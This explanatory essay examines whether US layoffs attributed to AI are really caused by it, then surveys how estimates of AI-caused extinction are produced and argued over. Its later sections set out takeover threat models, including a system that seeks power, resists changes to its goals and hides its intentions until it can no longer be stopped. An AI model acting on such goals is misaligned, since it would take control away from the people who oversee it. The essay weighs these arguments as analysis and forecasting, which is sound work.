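Most news stories about AI layoffs rely on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month the firm counts the job cuts American employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. It has counted AI separately since 2023. Employers named AI for 12,742 cuts in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026). *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an article on a German financial news site, reports that they named it for 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of all announced cuts.

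CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, tells traders that the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments and advises them to read it with caution. The count covers announced cuts, which a company may make much later or never. It also seems to list each cut under a single reason. In Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026), the ten largest reasons for cuts in the first half of 2026 add up to 97% of the total, which would be unlikely if one cut could have several reasons. So if a company cut jobs both because sales fell and because it had bought new software, the cuts would appear under only one of those reasons.

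The share of job cuts blamed on AI varies widely from month to month. It rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, when employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). From July to October, they blamed it for fewer than 20,000 cuts in total. In November the share rose to 28%, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026) noted that makers of consumer goods and insurers were now citing AI too. AI's ability to replace workers can't have risen and fallen this quickly. A few very large announcements could produce such swings, and so could a fashion for blaming AI in press releases.

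The totals are also small. Companies attributed an average of about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI in 2026, while American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, by the government's count. Companies blamed AI more often than in 2025, even though announced cuts of all kinds were 41% lower than in the same months of that year, when mass dismissals of government workers had raised the total.

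### Why a firm might name AI

Blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway is usually called "AI washing". A firm that says it is cutting jobs because customers are leaving gives shareholders a reason to sell, while the same cut sounds like progress if the firm says that software now does the work.

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools let a much smaller team do more, and the share price jumped by about a fifth. Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 a few years later, so over-hiring was an obvious alternative explanation for the cuts. Weak demand is a poor explanation, because Block reported healthy growth on the same day. That growth also makes it hard to tell how much of the share price jump came from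 Dorsey's claim about AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gives a more extreme example of investors' enthusiasm for AI, reporting that Allbirds shares rose about 600% after the company announced a move from footwear into AI.

Several economists doubted the reasons companies gave. Outlook Business quoted Daniel Zhao, who pointed out that a company can blame layoffs on AI when AI isn't the actual reason, and Fabian Stephany, who suspected that firms were using AI "to make good excuses". The forecasting firm Oxford Economics made a similar argument in January 2026, adding that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing unusually fast, and it wasn't. That is good evidence against mass replacement, but it doesn't show whether the firms in the Challenger count were telling the truth, because 142,393 jobs are less than a tenth of one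 percent of American employment, far too few to affect national productivity noticeably.

Comparing what firms tell the press with what they tell the state is more revealing. In March 2025, New York began asking employers, on the notice they must file before a mass layoff, whether automation was a cause. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed a notice had answered yes, according to press reports. Firms may have exaggerated AI's role to the press, or they may have understated it on the forms, perhaps because they feared that a yes would bring more questions from officials.

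Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs firms were cutting. He has an interest in saying so, because his firm invests in AI companies and public anger about lost jobs could bring restrictions on them. Even if he is right about the technology, his reason applies to only about a third of all the cuts that employers have attributed to AI in this count, because the rest came after December 2025.

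Employers also have reasons to hide automation. Customers and remaining staff may resent a firm that replaces people with software, so "restructuring" is a safer explanation. Employers gave restructuring as the reason for 54,661 job cuts in the first half of 2026, and nobody outside those companies knows how many of the cuts involved AI.

CBS News reported that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said the money that used to pay for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is taking over the work. A company may dismiss 500 people to pay for data centres even if no software can do their work. AI is in one sense a cause of those cuts, because the jobs might have survived without the spending. But the company hasn't automated those jobs, and a dismissed worker who reads "AI" in the press release will probably overestimate what machines can do.

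### Dividing the blame for 1,000 jobs

A hypothetical firm cuts 1,000 jobs and tells reporters that AI replaced them all. In fact, AI took over the work of 200 people. The firm cut another 500 jobs because customers were ordering less, and 300 because managers had hired too many people during a boom. It has blamed AI for five times as many job losses as AI caused.

The managers escape blame most clearly for the 300. No one may be to blame for the 500 if the whole market shrank, although shareholders would certainly have liked to know that orders were falling. AI isn't solely responsible even for the 200, because managers could have kept those people and used the software to do more work.

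To make this division for a real firm, an investigator would need records that companies rarely publish.

| Cause | Jobs | What the investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 200 | Logs of the tasks the software was doing before the cuts, and whether quality and output held up afterwards |
| Lower demand | 500 | Orders and workload for each team, before and after |
| Over-hiring | 300 | Headcount and workload per person, going back to before the boom |

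Outsiders can check whether a firm soon advertises the same jobs again or moves them to contractors abroad. If it does, the software probably wasn't doing the work. The best substitute for inside records is a comparison with similar firms that had the same drop in orders and the same history of hiring but no AI. If those firms cut 8% of their staff and the invented firm cut 10%, AI accounts for roughly the remaining two percentage points, or 200 jobs. This estimate could be wrong, because firms that buy AI early may differ in other ways.

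Even with perfect records, some job losses would have more than one cause. Suppose a team of 100 people handles 10,000 insurance claims a month, or 100 each. Claims fall to 8,000, and new AI software lets each person handle 125. Either change alone would reduce the team to 80. Together they reduce it to 64 (8,000 divided by 125), a loss of 36 jobs. If an investigator counts the fall in claims first, it explains 20 of the lost jobs and the software explains 16. In the other order, the software explains 20. AI's share is therefore 44% or 56%, depending on the order, and no data can show which order is right. Averaging the two is a reasonable convention, but giving AI's share to the nearest percent would be too precise.

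### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists studying AI's effect on employment mostly ignore the stated reasons for job losses and compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could hardly affect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could greatly speed up.

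Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10%. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would be at 110% of its old level instead of 89%. It is therefore 19% lower than it would have been (89/110 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have vanished. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and overall employment has held up.

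The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more, and departures fell. The Challenger figures count announced cuts, so they miss jobs that firms quietly stopped offering. AI could be getting too much blame for layoffs and too little for the drop in hiring.

The comparison shows a difference between kinds of jobs, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say it doesn't identify the cause. Their best evidence that AI is a cause comes from records of how people use the chatbot Claude. In some occupations people mostly have it do a task for them, and in others they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers lost ground where the first kind of use was common. The pattern weakened steadily with age, and when both kinds of use were compared together, the second had no clear effect on the young. An explanation based on interest rates or a technology slump wouldn't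 naturally predict these results.

Three of their own checks give reason to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. When they compared the most and least exposed jobs, the gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points, but it shrank to 9 after they adjusted for the share of people in each occupation with degrees. Something else may have gone wrong in graduate jobs, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the written knowledge that universities teach. The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT, although they then fell well below the old baseline. In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data over the same period.

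Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is a more likely cause than AI. Novices are harder to supervise and slower to learn when their colleagues are at home, so a remote firm may prefer experienced workers. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both arrived within a few years and affect mostly the same office jobs. The rankings of occupations by exposure to each have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

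The study used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Tested by itself, AI exposure predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers, comparing jobs two standard deviations apart in exposure. Remote work by itself predicted about the same. When both were tested together, the effect of remote work barely changed, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points among financial analysts relative to construction carpenters.

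A joint test of this kind depends on the minority of jobs where AI exposure and the ability to work remotely don't go together. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but must work on site, while family therapists can work remotely and are less exposed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors looked only at jobs that people can't do from home and still found slower growth for young workers in the more exposed ones. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on their own payroll data, and the effect of AI exposure remained. They attribute the disagreement to the data. It could also come from the definition of "junior", which one team based on age and the other on job titles and work history.

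Lambert and Schindler went beyond measures of exposure and looked at firms and regions that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022, where hiring did shift towards experienced people. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, so they could not test AI as an explanation in the same way. Their data also end in 2025, and the gap in the payroll records was still widening in mid-2026.

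Timing is a popular but somewhat shaky argument for blaming remote work, rather than AI, for the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming said that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler describe a clear downward break in their own data in late 2022. If Deming is right, something other than ChatGPT began the decline, but ChatGPT could still have made it worse.

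Fairlie and Wu asked whether the graduates of 2026 had more trouble finding work. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and looked at people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Because unemployment in this group always jumps in June, they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, to remove changes that affected everyone. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. They found some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 where remote work was more available.

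This is good evidence that no collapse has happened, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. If the survey reached, say, 1,500 such graduates each summer and 7% were unemployed, the rate would have to rise by nearly two percentage points from one summer to another before anyone could be confident that the rise wasn't chance. AI may also have hurt the comparison groups, and someone who studied programming and now works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids part of this problem by comparing graduates by what they studied. Among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

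AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start certain careers, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much, and there is a strong case that remote work is partly to blame. The evidence doesn't support blaming AI for every rejection a graduate receives, or dismissing talk of AI reducing jobs as "complete nonsense", as Fairlie and Wu quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang as doing.

### When foreigners get the blame instead

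People can also underestimate automation's role in job losses. American manufacturing lost nearly six million jobs between 2000 and 2010, and both imports and automation contributed. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, the political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) used survey evidence to show that Americans tended to blame trade for such losses. Economists generally gave automation the larger role. She argued that the mistake matters because it turns people against trade, and restricting trade wouldn't bring back jobs lost to automation.

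In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, to compare workers whose occupations faced different risks of automation. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after she controlled for the standard explanations of such views. She reasoned that if these workers had understood that the threat came from automation, their level of risk should have been largely unrelated to their opinion of foreigners.

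Wu inferred blame from policy views, and her design has a weakness similar to that of the studies of AI and remote work. Routine factory jobs are easy to automate and often easy to move abroad, so some of these workers may have had good reason to worry about trade. An experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) avoids this problem. They told people about layoffs and varied the stated cause among new technology, a fall in demand, bad management and a move abroad. Then they asked whether the government should do nothing, compensate the workers or restrict imports. Every cause except bad management increased support for restricting imports. Moves abroad increased it most, but technology also increased it, even though import limits would do nothing to reverse technological change.

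The public had some reason to blame trade, however. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. The economist Susan Houseman has criticised the claim that automation explains most of the loss of manufacturing jobs. That claim rests largely on rapid growth in output per worker, and much of that growth came from the way statisticians adjust for faster computers. How mistaken the public was therefore depends on an estimate that economists still dispute, but the experiment shows that at least some people support trade barriers when they have just read that a machine was responsible for job losses.

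Blaming a foreign rival is more satisfying than blaming a machine. People can suspect foreigners of cheating or wanting to take something from them, and a candidate can promise to punish them with a tariff. A welding robot has no intentions, and the American company that bought it may be the town's largest employer. Many people also regard new machinery as progress, which makes opposing it look foolish or hopeless. Pride may play a part too. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but preferred robots when they imagined losing their own jobs. Losing to another person invites an unflattering comparison, while few people feel humiliated that a robot welds faster. People who mind losing to a human more are likely to think more about human rivals when deciding whom to blame.

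People may be less forgiving of AI than of robots. Few voters in 2016 could have named a company that made factory robots, but by 2026 most had heard of OpenAI, and its chief executive was warning about its product on television. If people blame machines less because there is no human to resent, they should blame AI more than they blamed robots, especially when they know who made it. Repeating Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, naming an AI company in some versions of the story and referring only to software in others, would test this fairly cheaply.

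## Where estimates of the chance of extinction come from

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It describes how strongly that person expects the event and, unlike the chance of a house fire, isn't a measured frequency. Nobody can check it against records, as economists can check claims about AI and jobs against payrolls. People arrive at these numbers in three main ways: by judging directly, by collecting many people's judgements in a survey or tournament, or by splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

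### One person's judgement

The simplest method is to think about the question and name a number. On *Newsnight*, Hinton endorsed a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, which he considers "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss.

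Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews filmed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It approached its own contacts, and members of safety teams were more likely to agree to an interview.

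The same chance of extinction implies a different yearly risk depending on the period it covers. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20% over thirty years. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over thirty years would mean about 0.35% a year, while 10% over ten years would mean about 1%.

Direct judgement lets an experienced person use knowledge that is hard to put into words. But nobody else can see how that person weighed the evidence. People also choose round numbers like 10% when they mean that something is unlikely but still much too likely to be acceptable.

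### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys. Its general question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no time limit, and it covers survival under permanent subjugation as well as extinction.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median | Mean |
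|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (asked about "extremely bad" outcomes) | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, so the answers predate everything that happened that year. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. Three versions of the extinction question drew 1,489 answers between them, and 51% of those were at least 10%. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

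Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People like round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. It is higher than the median because a minority give very large figures.

With a response rate of 10%, the results could be skewed if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to reply to the 2023 survey. The invitations also left out clues about the survey's content, which makes it harder for worried people to select themselves. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. These checks are reassuring but can't reveal the opinions of people who never answered. In the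 most extreme case, if everyone missing from the 2024 analysis would have said zero, the mean would fall to about 1.5%. Some researchers at the leading AI companies are probably missing because those companies publish less than they used to, which left fewer of their researchers on the mailing list.

The wording affects the answers at least as much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for the general question. The probability of the specific case can't be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the broad category that contains it because the story is easier to imagine. Grace, Stewart and colleagues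 (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the range reflects these differences in wording.

The questions about timing have the same weakness. In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar events.

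Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction because the question promotes the idea. It may well, but nobody can find out what researchers think about extinction without mentioning it. Surveys can reasonably compensate by asking about other worries too, as AI Impacts does. Like the public, researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously without putting it first. In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

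Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer, smaller survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This result is less exact because the pollsters didn't ask for probabilities, and "major risk" could mean many things short of extinction.

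Some estimates now come from chatbots. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human estimates. A reader who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get the survey's estimate again, without seeing how much the researchers disagreed.

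### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, invited 89 of them and 80 experts to a tournament on threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they debated their reasons. The organisers could not reward accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to award or receive the prizes. They instead rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, on the theory that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is usually to think carefully about the question oneself.

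The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks on the disagreement. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each group had read the other's best arguments, so missing information can't explain much of the difference.

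A good record of forecasting elections is weaker evidence that someone can forecast a technology that changes quickly. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss doesn't prove that either group was wrong about extinction, because an AI system can be excellent at mathematics and harmless. But it is a reason not to treat a 0.38% chance of extinction as the sober estimate just because it came from superforecasters.

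The tournament's organisers also found that the form of the question affected the answers. They asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "one in X". Few people have an intuition for very small probabilities, and on a scale from 0 to 100 even 1% looks tiny.

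Newer forecasts from the same organisation cover a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute's panel estimated the chance of this in May and June 2026. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
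|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who accepted these medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. So two people who agree about how dangerous a very capable AI system would be can still have quite different p(doom)s if they disagree about how soon anyone will build one. The panel also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything on this scale happened.

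The definition of "catastrophic" needs checking in every such study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the death of a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people), so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside the panel's figures.

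### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps to make his reasoning easier to check. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms them at important tasks, at a feasible cost | 65% |
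| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A critic can dispute one of the numbers, such as the 40% for safety, and see how much changing it affects the result.

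Multiplying probabilities magnifies small disagreements. Five steps at 80% each give 0.8^5, or about 33%, while five steps at 50% give about 3%. Both 80% and 50% are plausible answers to a hard question about the future, yet the results differ by a factor of ten. When other people filled in Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers, their answers showed where they disagreed, but their totals still ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI).

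Splitting an argument into more steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the next one should go up. Similarly, five steps in an argument about AI that each look like 50% today might be 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90% given that the earlier steps have happened, because people who have already failed to control powerful systems will probably fail again. The product is then 23% instead of 3%.

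Doubt about the numbers has a similar effect. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that all five steps deserve 80% or that all deserve 50%, the right estimate is the average of the two products, 33% and 3%, which is 18%. Averaging each step to 65% first and then multiplying gives only 12%.

The bias can also make catastrophe look too likely. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 67%. Anyone who uses this method should estimate both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one of the lists of steps is wrong.

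The psychologist Steven Pinker distrusts this style of reasoning. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI add "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract argument. Multiplying the probabilities is a good way to expose such a chain, because each added assumption lowers the result. But the complaint applies only if the conclusion needs every assumption, and some may describe only one of several routes to it. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each give a combined chance of almost 9%.

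### The argument behind the numbers

These figures depend largely on how convincing people find one argument. The philosophers and AI policy researchers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it with an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. The argument is stronger without that step, because machines could also overtake people slowly:

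1. Companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything, and they will probably succeed.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. King Midas got precisely what he asked for, and then he couldn't eat.
3. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to stay running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal.
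4. People would lose a serious conflict with a system that plans better than they do.

So people will probably lose control for good, and may well die, unless they work out how to give such systems the right goals or decide not to build them. This argument covers only part of what a p(doom) includes, and someone who rejects it could still fear an AI-designed virus. Swoboda and colleagues separate AI that pursues the wrong goals from accidents and misuse, and mention a drug-design program that scientists repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

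In October 2026 Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in open letters. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker declined because he thinks such debates are confrontational and don't serve the truth. In his letter, Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any real mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

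Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties. He cited research in which one underlying factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI models' test scores, so models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. He also described a joke paper from 2017 which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, though a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. And he reminded Pinker of earlier doubts that had proved wrong. In 2022, when language models failed to add one trophy to two, Pinker had guessed that scaling them up wouldn't fix such failures.

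Alexander is right that the word "intelligence" is precise enough for this argument, but his cruise ship example doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. Nobody can work out how a new virus will behave in people by reasoning alone, and an AI system trying to create one would need laboratories, time and probably human helpers. That should slow the system down and give people chances to notice. But this is a much weaker reason for confidence now that companies are already connecting their models to laboratories and the internet.

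Pinker has also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* answered that he had missed the argument. They argued that even a system with nothing like an ape's temperament would seek power, because power is useful for nearly any goal.

Thorstad's criticism of that answer is more precise. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that a system will pursue power, let alone enough power to disempower all of humanity. Money is useful to almost everyone, yet most people don't rob banks. Defenders can reply that most people have consciences, fear prison and want other things besides money, and that nobody knows how to guarantee the equivalent in a machine. The disagreement is then about how training shapes a system's goals, which researchers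 can study. Thorstad seems right that the general argument can't settle this alone.

He also disputes the intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so a self-improving system might need ever more effort for each further gain. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Klainerman argues that programs that improve bits of their own code don't amount to a process that keeps itself going without people. He compares them to the many components of life that chemists have made but never assembled into a living cell. He expects humans to supply the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

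Both are good arguments against the idea that a machine could become godlike in a week. They are less useful against the short version of the argument, in which people and their AI tools could reach superintelligence together over many years. Slower progress would lower the risk mainly by giving people time to learn how to control the systems, if they used that time to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues examine three popular counterarguments that philosophers had mostly ignored. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Thorstad has also made this claim, but experiments on individuals have not supported it, and warnings of extinction could still be true even if they were distracting. Advocates of this argument add that such talk drives investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. Although funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year,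 to $25.2 billion, the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry about extinction.

According to the argument from human frailty, the danger comes from people's greed, malice and carelessness, not from the machines. This is a fair point about blame, but it isn't a reason to lower estimates of the chance of extinction. If careless people build a system they can't control, everyone is in the same danger whether the people or the machine are to blame.

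The argument about checkpoints for intervention deserves more weight. Nobody will go from today's models to an all-powerful one in a single step, so people will have many opportunities to stop, test and repair. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the step from damaging behaviour to permanent loss of power already allows for this. Whether 40% is too high depends on whether warning signs will be visible, whether governments and companies will act on them despite competition, and whether a system could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was divided over much the same question.

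A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some forecasters presumably give low figures because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Citing those figures as a reason not to restrict it would therefore misuse them.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most of these arguments concern what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) calls decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down the institutions that societies rely on, until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights. For example, a large cyberattack might do much more damage if people have stopped trusting official advice after years of seeing fake videos.

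Carlsmith's chain of steps ends with AI systems seizing power, so it leaves out a collapse in which no system pursues a goal. The harms in such a collapse also make one another worse, which a fixed sequence of steps represents badly. AI Impacts' wording about "disempowerment" seems to allow for a slow loss of control, but we can't tell which respondents had one in mind.

The sociological objection to such scenarios is that they leave out people's reactions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's account and a similar one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. He argues that both include only feedback that makes things worse. He considers them largely examples of technological determinism, since society slides towards disaster while nobody organises,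 strikes, votes or fights. He expects major conflict well before that point. He also coins the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that expectations of superintelligence could cause even if it never arrived. Similarly, customers who believe that a bank will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money.

Jedlička published his paper in August 2026, and the public alarm and calls for a slowdown in September gave it some support. Any forecast that simply extended the spring's trends would have missed them. He shows that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios include, which is a good reason to be less certain of a gradual collapse. It is a rather weak reason to lower a p(doom), because he doesn't show that the additional possibilities are safer. People might react by passing sensible laws, or they might start a war over chips.

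### Whether the research literature is speculative

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic work on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support. Many papers compared AI with humans as if the two were rivals. Quite a few linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered infrastructure, politics or corporate power.

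In September 2024, the researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and read the 81 that remained. They chose these databases because they expected peer review to ensure good arguments.

Searching only for journal articles probably explains a good part of the result. According to the review, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The search excludes Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's original report and MIRI's essays, as well as much technical work on AI safety, which researchers often release without waiting for a journal. Many technical papers on how to control AI systems also never use the phrase "human extinction". The review therefore covers what journals have accepted much better than it covers the best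 case for concern, which doesn't rely on sentience.

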